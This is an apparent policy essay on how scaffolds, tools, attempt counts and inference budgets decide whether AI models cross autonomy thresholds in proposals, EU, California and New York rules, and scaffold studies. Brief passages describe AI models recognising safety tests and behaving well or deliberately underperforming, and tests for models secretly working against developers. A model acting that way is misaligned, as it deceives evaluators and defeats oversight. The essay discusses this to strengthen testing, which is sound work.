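# Test conditions in legal definitions of AI autonomy: scaffold, tools, attempts and inference budget

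## Why a definition of autonomy needs stated test conditions

An autonomy threshold is a legal or policy line that an AI model crosses when testers show that it can complete specified tasks without human help. Several proposals for governing advanced AI depend on such a threshold. They would leave most AI systems in use as tools and restrict or forbid highly capable systems that can act on their own. Whether a model crosses the threshold in a test depends partly on the program that runs it, the tools it may use, the computation it may spend, the number of tries, any extra training and any human help. These make up the test configuration, which is everything a tester holds fixed apart from the model and the tasks. If a definition does not specify the configuration, two competent testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

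### Proposals that turn on autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Systems that lack one of these properties could remain in use as tools, with stronger safeguards for more powerful systems. For systems with all three, Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm and require a national authority to approve the safety plan before training begins. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing, among other things, that its system is "passive".

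Aguirre's appendices contain two wordings that a tester could try to apply. Strong autonomy covers a system that is "able to perform, or can easily be made to perform, many-step tasks" or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. A passive system is "very limited in its ability even under modest modification" to do such things without direct human involvement. Both wordings cover what someone could turn the system into, as well as the system as delivered. Aguirre does not state what counts as "easily", who does the modifying, how many steps make "many", or how often the system has to succeed. He leaves company consortia to define terms with non-profits and government agencies. He is far more exact about computation, the other quantity he wants to limit. One appendix sets out which calculations count toward a model's total and excludes discarded training trials.

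The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) appeared a month before Aguirre's essay and has nearly the same risk tiers, but its definition of strong autonomy covers only a system that "is able to perform" many-step tasks. It omits Aguirre's clause about what a system can easily be made to perform. Its wording excludes a chat model without tools, while Aguirre's might include one, since a programmer can supply the tools. Both documents list GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, yet Aguirre's table of capabilities notes that language models "can be made agents via wrappers", which are programs around the model. GPT-4 is therefore a sound example only if the tester leaves the wrapper off, or if the resulting agent performs too badly to count, and neither document specifies which.

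Whether a model counts as strongly autonomous can change what its developer must do. The Future of Life Institute puts o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, in Risk Tier 2, which is for systems strong in two of the three properties. The developer of a Tier 2 system must register it before training and, before deployment, get approval for an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm. If o3 were found strongly autonomous, it would move to Tier 3, where authorities must approve the safety plan in advance and later certify a formal verification that the system meets its specifications, including a kill-switch that nobody can remove.

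*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower class, which it calls long-term planning agents (LTPAs). The definition, as an interviewer for the Center for AI Policy read it to lead author Michael Cohen, covers an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The core proposal is that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". The definition therefore depends on what the algorithm was designed to do, and the question of measurement arises in deciding whether an LTPA is "sufficiently capable". In the interview, Cohen proposed writing the definition into law together with proxies for the level of capability.

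Cohen preferred proxies to tests because an advanced agent that recognises a safety test has an incentive to behave well until it passes. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Cohen was a fellow, argues that a tester cannot learn whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. This argument concerns what a system is inclined to do, but it applies in part to autonomy thresholds, which concern what a system is able to do, because a system that recognises a test might also perform below its ability.

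A regulator can add up training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, without running a test and so without choosing test conditions. Takayuki Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that it is the only specific criterion that Cohen and colleagues suggest for "dangerously capable" systems. But Osogami argues that much of the reasoning ability of current agents comes from computation they do while working, which a limit on training compute does not cover. He would restrict how many consecutive actions an agent may take on its own, and raise that limit as experience shows shorter sequences to be safe. A count of actions still depends on the surrounding program, because one agent may issue fifty commands one at a time, while another writes them into a script and runs it as one action.

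*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Aguirre describes as more centralised than his own, proposes a more sweeping prohibition. Its national policies, listed in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, would prohibit dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking, and would require companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. This is harder than demonstrating an ability, because one success proves that a model can do something, while a failure proves only that it did not succeed under those conditions on that occasion. The list does not indicate which tools, how much time or how many failures would satisfy the requirement. Since a tester has to run a model to test it, the rule also needs to distinguish permitted tests from forbidden runs.

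### The model, the scaffold and the agent loop

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. On its own, the model cannot open a file, send a message or recall an earlier conversation. Aguirre compares it to a person who must produce words at a fixed rate, with no pauses to think and no tools.

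The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that gives it instructions, passes its tool calls, manages its memory and decides when it stops. A tool call is a piece of text in an agreed format that the scaffold treats as a request to do something. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty piece of software. One attempt, meaning one complete run at the task from a fresh start, goes as follows:

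1. The scaffold sends the model an instruction that describes the fault, lists the tools (say, a command line and a file editor) and explains how to call them.
2. The model outputs text that ends in a tool call, for instance a command to list the files.
3. The scaffold runs the command on a test computer and captures the result.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record of the run and sends the record back to the model, which outputs its next call: open a file, change a line, start the software again.
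5. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a submission, or until the scaffold halts the run at a limit on tokens, steps, money or time. Such a limit is the inference budget.
6. The tester scores the submission, for example by running checks on the repaired software that the model never saw.

Whoever builds the test makes choices at each of these points that can affect the result without changing the model's weights. Without a command line, the model can only describe a repair. When the record grows longer than the model can take in at once, the scaffold has to cut or summarise it, and a careless cut may remove an error message the model needed. A limit of thirty steps fails a model that would have finished at step forty. Some scaffolds start a second copy of the model to check the first copy's work.

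*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and argues that their definitions often confuse a model's capability with the architecture around it. On this account, a state-of-the-art model that only answers in text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to write to a database is highly agentic. The paper concludes that autonomy is structural and does not come in degrees. That conclusion goes too far for an autonomy threshold, because whether the software gets repaired depends on both the model and the scaffold. The loop allows a model to act, but a weak model in an excellent loop may repeat one failed command until the budget runs out.

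### The score as a function of three things

Write *s*(*M*, *D*, *C*) for the score of model *M* on a set of tasks *D* under test configuration *C*. If a law places the line at *T*, then "model *M* exceeds line *T*" is shorthand for

*s*(*M*, *D*, *C*) > *T*.

Even with *M*, *D* and *T* settled, the statement is neither true nor false until someone specifies *C*, just as "*x* is greater than 5" is neither until *x* has a value.

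An invented case makes this concrete. Let the tasks be one hundred software repairs and the line 50 percent. Through a plain chat window, where a person pastes in the faulty code and applies whatever the model returns once, the model repairs 12 percent. With a simple scaffold, a command line and one attempt per task, it repairs 38 percent. After engineers have spent a month fitting a scaffold to this model, and with ten times the inference budget, it repairs 64 percent. All three figures are correct. A developer who reports 38 percent and a critic who reports 64 percent agree about the model, and disagree about which configuration the law means. Fixing only part of the configuration does not end the dispute, because a rule that prescribes the scaffold and leaves the budget open still allows more than one answer. (A later section gives measured effects of the scaffold on real models.)

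Some drafters leave the choice of test conditions to an agency. Commenting on a proposed US federal framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the framework "relies on measurement and definitions that do not exist". Terms such as loss of control and recursive self-improvement lack agreed evaluation methods, and the framework would have CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, develop them later with the firms being measured. Delegation may be sensible, since test methods become outdated faster than statutes. But the legal threshold stays undefined until the agency acts, and the firms being measured will then have helped set it.

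### Three meanings of "can"

Everyday use of "can" covers at least three different claims about a model, and each gives a different rule.

On the *obtainable* reading, a model can do the tasks if it exceeds the line under at least one configuration that somebody could put together. If 𝒞 is the set of these configurations, the condition is that the largest value of *s*(*M*, *D*, *C*) over all *C* in 𝒞 is greater than *T*. Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform" is a claim of this type, with 𝒞 limited to configurations that are easy to reach.

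The *standard* reading requires the model to exceed the line under one reference configuration, which a regulator prescribes and uses for every model. The Future of Life Institute's wording, "is able to perform", fits this reading fairly well, except that it does not specify a standard. If the reference configuration belongs to 𝒞, the obtainable reading covers every model that the standard reading covers. The reverse does not hold, because the invented model above, with 38 percent under the simple scaffold and 64 percent under the fitted one, crosses the line only on the obtainable reading.

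On the *dependable* reading, a model can do a task only if it succeeds nearly every time. This requirement concerns the success rate and can be combined with either choice of configuration. It is hard to meet because the risk of failure accumulates across steps. Aguirre points out that in a task of twenty steps, each step must be about 97 percent reliable for the whole task to succeed about half the time (0.97^20 is about 0.54). The risk also accumulates across repeated attempts. If a model has a 64 percent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds five times in a row only about 11 percent of the time.

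The right reading for a law depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. A hospital that wants to hand over its scheduling needs an agent that succeeds reliably. But an agent trying to break into a computer network can fail a hundred times and try again, so one success under obtainable conditions may be enough.

The obtainable reading also depends on how cheaply people can improve a model after its developer has trained it. In a 2023 paper, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Tom Davidson and co-authors surveyed published techniques such as tool use, scaffolding, better prompts and choosing among several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised the benchmark score equally. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning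 (further training on a small scale) typically cost under 1 percent as much as the original training. These estimates describe the models of that time and rely on other people's results, but they suggest that a phrase like "modest modification" can cover a great deal of improvement.

### Two errors

A threshold can wrongly exempt a capable model, which then goes into use as a tool (a *false pass*), or wrongly restrict a model that could not have done the harm (a *false catch*).

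Poor elicitation can cause false passes. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A clumsy scaffold, a missing tool or a short budget can cause under-elicitation, a result below what the model can achieve. The danger is greatest for models that are already general and highly capable, because they need only autonomy to complete the combination of properties that Aguirre wants to restrict. He concedes that it may be hard to build such a model so that nobody can easily make it autonomous.

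Tests that are too generous produce false positives, meaning that the law covers models it should not. If a model gets a thousand attempts and an examiner picks out the one that worked, or if an expert supplies a hint whenever the model stalls, the score may reflect performance that no user will ever obtain. Overbroad proxies also produce false positives. When the interviewer for the Center for AI Policy asked Cohen how to avoid restricting useful and harmless models, he answered that nobody knows in advance which models those are and that there would be false positives. Accepting them is defensible if the alternative is a system that escapes human control, but hard to justify in a law aimed at smaller harms.

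Counting results from more test configurations means that a definition misses fewer systems it should cover, but also covers more that it shouldn't. Raising the score threshold has the opposite effect. Stating the configuration doesn't remove this trade-off, but it lets a second tester repeat the measurement and find mistakes. If the definition doesn't state a configuration, a developer can truthfully advertise the score from its best scaffold and report the score from its plainest scaffold to the regulator.

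## What present laws, codes and company policies say about testing

The European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not set an autonomy threshold. They cover models mainly on the basis of training compute. Covered developers run capability tests later, when they have to assess their models' risks. The most detailed rules for these tests are in a voluntary European code of practice, which addresses scaffolds, tools, computation and model versions but gives numbers for almost none of them.

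### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so it cannot distinguish an agent from a chat program. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) advise assessing each system's own characteristics rather than applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

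*Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, sets out two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The first applies if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that the model has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes these capabilities if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the second, the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

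High-impact capabilities, under Article 3, are those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The line therefore moves with the leading model, and any comparison involves two test configurations. In the notation of the previous section, model *M* qualifies on a set of tasks *D* if

*s*(*M*, *D*, *C*) ≥ *s*(*L*, *D*, *C*′),

where *L* is the leading model and *C*′ is whatever configuration produced its recorded score. Suppose that *L* has a recorded score of 60 percent on the hundred software repairs, from a scaffold that engineers fitted to it. The invented model from the previous section falls short with its simple scaffold (38 percent) and qualifies with its fitted one (64 percent). Neither article requires *C* and *C*′ to match.

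The designation route comes closer to an autonomy test. Its criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, and Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the European Commission's text, gives examples of them. They include a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to", alongside the size of its training data and the number of its users. The Commission weighs the criteria together, so a high level of autonomy is not necessarily decisive. The recital provides no scale for autonomy. It is also unclear whether "access" covers only the tools a developer supplies or also those a customer could easily connect. For most current models, customers could connect many more tools than the developer supplies.

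Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission could use a delegated act to specify a reference configuration in EU law without rewriting the Act.

For now, the EU AI Act relies mainly on training compute to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Recital 111, this figure includes compute used before deployment for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It excludes compute used while a model works on a task, and Osogami criticised proposals based on training compute for this omission. According to the recital, people may also understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, when deployers interact with it.

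The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the European code doubted that the threshold of 10^25 operations would last. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they explained that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, whereas some estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to explore other thresholds, including ones related to capability. A capability threshold would cover fewer models that are merely large, but each classification would depend on how the model was tested.

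Once a model is in the class, *Article 55*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires its provider to evaluate it under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements can conflict because a standardised protocol stays the same from one model to the next, while the state of the art changes every few months. A fixed protocol suits the standard reading of "can", and testing at the state of the art is closer to the obtainable reading.

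### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a procedure for meeting the duty to evaluate, mostly by reference to the state of the art rather than a fixed protocol. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, expected regulators to presume that a signatory who follows the Code complies with the EU AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter, however, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

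Appendix 3.2 contains the main rule on elicitation. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise two risks: under-elicitation, and deception by the model during the test, such as deliberate underperformance. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". As examples of what a tester may adjust, the appendix lists computation at test time, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, along with fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It then sets two minimums:

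- The tester must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario.
- The tester must match the expected use context, for example with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent tools. This context includes integrations that the provider plans or considers, and those it knows to exist for similar models unless it can exclude a similar use of its own.

The first minimum depends on who the misuse actor is. A lone amateur might download a public scaffold, while a criminal group could pay engineers to build one, and the signatory chooses between them when it writes the risk scenario. The Code is much more precise about attackers who try to steal model weights. Its glossary describes non-state attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. A law could describe the misuse actor for elicitation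 in the same terms, so that a second tester could judge whether the first had tried hard enough.

In the invented software example, a scenario with a well-funded attacker would lead to the 64 percent configuration, with its month of engineering. If the scenario involved only a careless office worker, the first minimum would demand less. The general duty to minimise under-elicitation would still apply, though, and a tester who stopped at 38 percent would have to defend that decision. The Code offers no figure for how much engineering is enough. (A later section weighs this approach against a prescribed scaffold.)

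Appendix 3.4 states that testers should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluations, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is about as long as the engineers in the invented example spent on their scaffold alone. The 20 days are a minimum for the testers' work and do not limit how long the model may work on a task. For the model's work, the appendix requires "adequate" compute budgets that allow sufficiently long runs, parallel execution and re-runs. It also requires engineering support so that testers can find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score.

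Under Appendix 3.4, testers should also have access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This is because a model that refuses to attack a test server may still be able to do it, and someone who steals the weights or removes the training may get a version that does not refuse.

The Code settles few test conditions well, but it is fairly clear about which versions of a model count. Under its glossary, a "model" can include many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For the assessment of systemic risk, the word generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A provider therefore cannot test only the plain chat version if it also sells one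 with command-line access. When the Code compares models with each other, however, "model" means a single version.

The Code lists autonomy under both the model and its set-up. Its list of model capabilities includes the capability "to operate autonomously", and a separate list of affordances (what the model's surroundings allow it to do) includes the level of human oversight, with "degree of model autonomy" as the example. Osmond and Jego would put autonomy only in the second list. Including it in both also accounts for the model's contribution, but the Code gives testers no way to combine the two entries into one verdict.

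Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines its own risk tiers, so there is no common threshold at which that verdict would matter. The tiers must be measurable, be based on model capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. Every signatory has to assess loss of control as one of four risks, so at least one signatory's tiers will usually cover autonomy. CSET sees an advantage in setting tiers in advance, because a provider then cannot relax its standard shortly before a release. But a provider can keep its tier at "completes half of the tasks" and still change the result by allowing three attempts instead of the previous ten. Signatories must add a safety margin for uncertainty, one source of which is under-elicitation, according to Samwald and colleagues, but each signatory chooses the size of its margin.

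Appendix 3 has no specific rule on attempts or human help. The glossary suggests adequate sample sizes, re-runs under different conditions and disclosure of the test environment's parameters. These make a success rate more precise, but they don't settle whether a model that succeeds once in ten attempts "can" do the task, or whether a result still counts after an engineer has restarted a stalled run with a hint.

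The reporting rules partly make up for this. In a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, the signatory describes how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model, and how the scores compare across versions and settings. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. These samples could show an official, for example, that a scaffold kept cutting off error messages. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory searches for them and fails to appoint any, or the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The similar-safety exemption requires, among other conditions, that the new model score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, so a weak configuration would again favour the provider.

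The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. CSET criticised this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny. Under the same limit, a rival laboratory or a university could seldom repeat the test used to decide whether a model met an autonomy threshold.

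### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the law's compute threshold as 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. MultiState (2025) reports that "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have more extensive duties.

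New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has almost the same structure. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The act defines a frontier model by training compute. The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

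A developer can check both figures without testing a model, but they are poor measures of the model's autonomy. A small company could build an excellent agent from a model below the compute threshold and have no duties under either law's frontier rules, yet those rules would cover a very large model that only answers questions.

Both laws let large developers set their own capability thresholds. According to MultiState, California requires the developer's published framework to define and assess the threshold at which a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York's law, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, similarly refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and permits several tiers. The laws specify a level of harm, but the developer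 has to translate it into tasks, a passing score and a test configuration, so two companies could choose very different configurations and both comply.

New York also requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body published a reference configuration, companies would have to explain how they handle it but would not have to use it.

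California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any third-party evaluators among the contents the law provides for. A summary of results need not include how many attempts a model had. Developers may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and a detailed account of a good scaffold could plausibly count as a trade secret.

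The New York law may discourage developers from describing their tests precisely. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and Morrison Foerster puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A promise to run ten attempts per task with a stated token budget is much easier for the state's attorney general to check than a promise of "rigorous testing". The penalties are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, but lawyers still tend to prefer the vaguer wording.

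### What developers disclose about their tests

Since these laws and the Code leave so much to developers, a company's own report on a model is often the closest thing to a working definition of the test configuration. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* (November 2025) compared eight developers' reporting with Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information for Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned".

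Anthropic reported the widest range of techniques. In cybersecurity tests it used flexible token limits, a code editor, a terminal, and a scaffold that reset the run and summarised its record automatically. In tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it used agentic scaffolds, helpful-only versions of its models, and prompts that it revised after studying failures. For long virology questions it reported pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

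OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking exercises and multiple runs for tests of AI self-improvement, which included software repairs and machine-learning engineering. According to the Institute's summary, OpenAI also applied scaffolds, prompting and custom training "where relevant". OpenAI's report did not specify which technique it used in which evaluation, so another tester could not reproduce a particular score.

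Google DeepMind used scaffolds in tests of cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and in deceptive-alignment tests, which look for signs that a model could secretly work against its developer. It gave the model 10 to 50 attempts in the cybersecurity tests and 50 retries in the deceptive-alignment tests. For machine-learning research it reported both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each about 32 hours in total. A budget expressed only in total hours would not distinguish between them, although a task that needs 90 minutes of uninterrupted work is possible only in the two-hour runs.

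These differences are large enough to change whether a model meets a legal threshold. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 41 percent in five attempts (pass@5) and about 72 percent in twelve (pass@12). With a threshold of 50 percent, the same model would fall below it with five attempts and above it with twelve. Appendix 3.2 does not rule out either number of attempts.

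The comparison measures only what companies disclosed, so a developer marked "Not Mentioned" may still have tried elicitation. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also not on the Commission's list of signatories and had not promised to follow the appendix. xAI's entry is harder to excuse because xAI signed the chapter. Still, signatories must give their full account to the AI Office, not to the public, and the models in the comparison date from 2025.

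The table below compares the rules in each text with what the three companies reported doing. "Developer decides" means the laws leave the matter to the company's own framework.

| Condition | AI Act | Code of Practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Company reports, from the Future of Life Institute comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Presumption above 10^25 operations; capability evaluation; Commission designation | Providers that sign | Training compute; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Three of eight developers reported on elicitation |
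| Scaffold | No specific rule | State of the art; at least match misuse actors and expected use | Developer decides | All three used scaffolds; OpenAI did not specify for which tests |
| Tools | A criterion for designation, with no test rule | Same minimums as for the scaffold | Developer decides | All three used tools in cybersecurity tests |
| Inference budget | No specific rule | "Adequate" for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs; no figure | Developer decides | Flexible token limits (Anthropic); runs of 45 minutes and two hours (Google DeepMind) |
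| Attempts | No specific rule | Suggests re-runs; no number or success rate | Developer decides | 5 (Anthropic, virology); 12 (OpenAI, hacking); 10 to 50 (Google DeepMind, cybersecurity) |
| Model version | No specific rule | Most advanced, least safeguarded and widely used versions | Developer decides | Helpful-only versions at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Further training | Fine-tuning before deployment counts towards compute | Fine-tuning is a listed technique; no limit on amount | Developer decides | Custom training at OpenAI |
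| Human help during an attempt | No specific rule | No specific rule | Developer decides | No information |
| Time for testers | No specific rule | At least 20 business days, as an indication | Developer decides | No information |

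## How the scaffold changes the measured result

The Code of Practice asks developers to test with state-of-the-art scaffolding, and all three companies that described their elicitation used scaffolds. Neither the Code nor the companies' practice establishes which scaffold a tester should use, and the choice can move a model across a legal threshold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same questions with three scaffolds, and the model's accuracy ranged from 56 to 84 percent. Other studies found much smaller effects, mostly on questions that a model can answer without a scaffold.

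### What each part of a scaffold does

The scaffold's instructions state the goal, describe the tools and specify the answer's format. A model that has never seen a program's commands will often invent some, which the program will reject. An automatic grader scores answers to GAIA, the benchmark of general-assistant questions that Starace used, and it may mark a correct figure wrong if it appears inside a sentence of explanation. Two of Starace's scaffolds therefore include an instruction to return only the value.

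The loop of reasoning and tool calls, usually called ReAct, lets a model recover from a wrong first guess. If a command to open a spreadsheet fails because the file is really a PDF, the model can read the error and try a different program.

Some scaffolds also call the model separately for planning and for review, with different instructions for each. A planner without tools writes out the steps before any work starts, which makes the model less likely to spend its whole budget on its first idea. A reviewer reads the proposed answer and either accepts it or sends it back with a reason. The reviewer doesn't have the correct answer, so review can lead to a corrected answer only if the model can recognise its own mistake.

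Context management determines how much of the run's record remains available to the model. In Starace's reruns of failed attempts, the software cut the record to 200,000 tokens when it grew too long, dropping the oldest tool results first. Another method, compaction, replaces old material with a summary. A model that has lost the record of a failed approach may try that approach again until it runs out of steps, which one line in a summary could prevent.

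Error handling determines whether a technical fault ends the attempt. In Starace's tests, when a web page request failed, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's software library could not read, and the attempt ended. After Starace patched the library, the model received the failure as an ordinary message, and some attempts continued. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, added a supervisor program that restarts the agent after a crash or a freeze, up to ten times per run, and normally resumes the same conversation. Without the supervisor, the same crash would count as a failed task.

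The stopping and submission rule determines when an attempt is over. If a model ran out of time before submitting anything, Starace scored the attempt as wrong, even if the record already contained the answer. A scaffold that asks for a final answer shortly before the limit would collect that answer. Models also stop too early. When Rodionov's agent does this, a small script resumes the conversation with a reminder of the goal, so stopping early hurts its result much less.

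### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace, an independent researcher, registered the hypotheses and the method before collecting any data. The test used 53 GAIA questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, which require work such as browsing the web and reading files. Each of five models made three attempts at every question with each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a single loop with the standard prompt from the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests.
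- Planner-actor-rater, in which a planner breaks the task down, an actor carries out the steps with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

The scores below are averages over all attempts (pass@1), so making three attempts gives more precise figures without giving the model extra chances. They cover Level 2 and exclude the attempts Starace flagged for the Anthropic software error.

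| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap, in points | Against a 70 percent line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | Always below |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | Changes sides |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | Changes sides |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | Changes sides |
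| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | Always above |

If a law set its autonomy threshold at 70 percent of these questions, it would cover only GPT-5.5 when the models were tested with ReAct, but every model except Haiku when they were tested with either of the other scaffolds.

Some of these changes are more certain than others. Gemini fell short of the 70 percent line with ReAct, but two more correct attempts out of 258 would have put it over. Sonnet's 71.0 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 62 to 79 percent, so it could easily have fallen below the line with a different set of questions. The change is clearest for Opus, because neither its interval with ReAct (about 48 to 64 percent) nor its interval with planner-actor-rater (about 76 to 91 percent) includes 70 percent.

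How technical errors are counted also affects the verdict. The Anthropic fault ended attempts almost only with the two planning scaffolds, and it affected about a sixth of Opus's Level 2 attempts with planner-actor-rater. If those attempts count as failures, Opus's best score drops to 69.8 percent, its gap halves to 14 points, and Gemini is the only model that changes sides. Excluding the attempts seems fairer, because the model did not cause the fault, but it inflates the model's score if the fault mostly affected harder questions. A legal definition would need a rule for attempts that end because of a fault outside the model.

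A larger problem is that the ReAct scaffold had different tools. It used a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The differences between ReAct and the other scaffolds therefore combine the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and between those two no model crosses the 70 percent line. They still differ enough to matter at other lines. Haiku scores 51 percent with planner-actor-rater and 25 percent with planner-then-executor, while Gemini does better with planner-then-executor, at 86 percent against 75. A regulator who prescribed planner-then-executor for everyone would halve Haiku's score and give Gemini its best one. (The next section considers whether a law should prescribe a scaffold at all.)

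Starace expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold, since a strong model might make up for a poor scaffold. With the flagged errors removed, this held for Anthropic's models at Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the most capable of the three. But at Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all five models. A poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused on hard tasks. Or the gap at Level 1 may have been small because Opus scored above 80 percent with every scaffold and had little room to improve. Starace's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a regulator can't assume that the choice of scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

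The better scores did not come from longer runs. At Level 2, averaged over the five models, ReAct made 22 tool calls and produced about 4,800 tokens of output per attempt, compared with 6 calls and 2,900 tokens for planner-then-executor. Some of this difference may come from the tools, because a browser can take several calls to find what one search returns. In attempts where a tool call failed, the model still reached the right answer 38 percent of the time with ReAct and 57 percent with planner-actor-rater. This may be because the rater catches errors and sends the work back, but Starace did not test this explanation.

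Planning did not help on questions with attached documents, where Starace most expected it to, but there were only 16 such questions. The study ran every model with its reasoning mode off to limit costs. A model that reasons at length before it acts may do some of its own planning, so a separate planner might help it less.

### Missing instructions and lost memory

Instructions can make an even larger difference than the choice of loop. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave six models office tasks, such as updating an on-call rota, in working imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. The researchers could add skill files, which explain each service's commands, and a "meta prompt" of ten rules that they wrote after studying failures in a pilot. On OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies, the models completed 0 to 8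 percent of the ordinary tasks without either addition and 39 to 63 percent with both.

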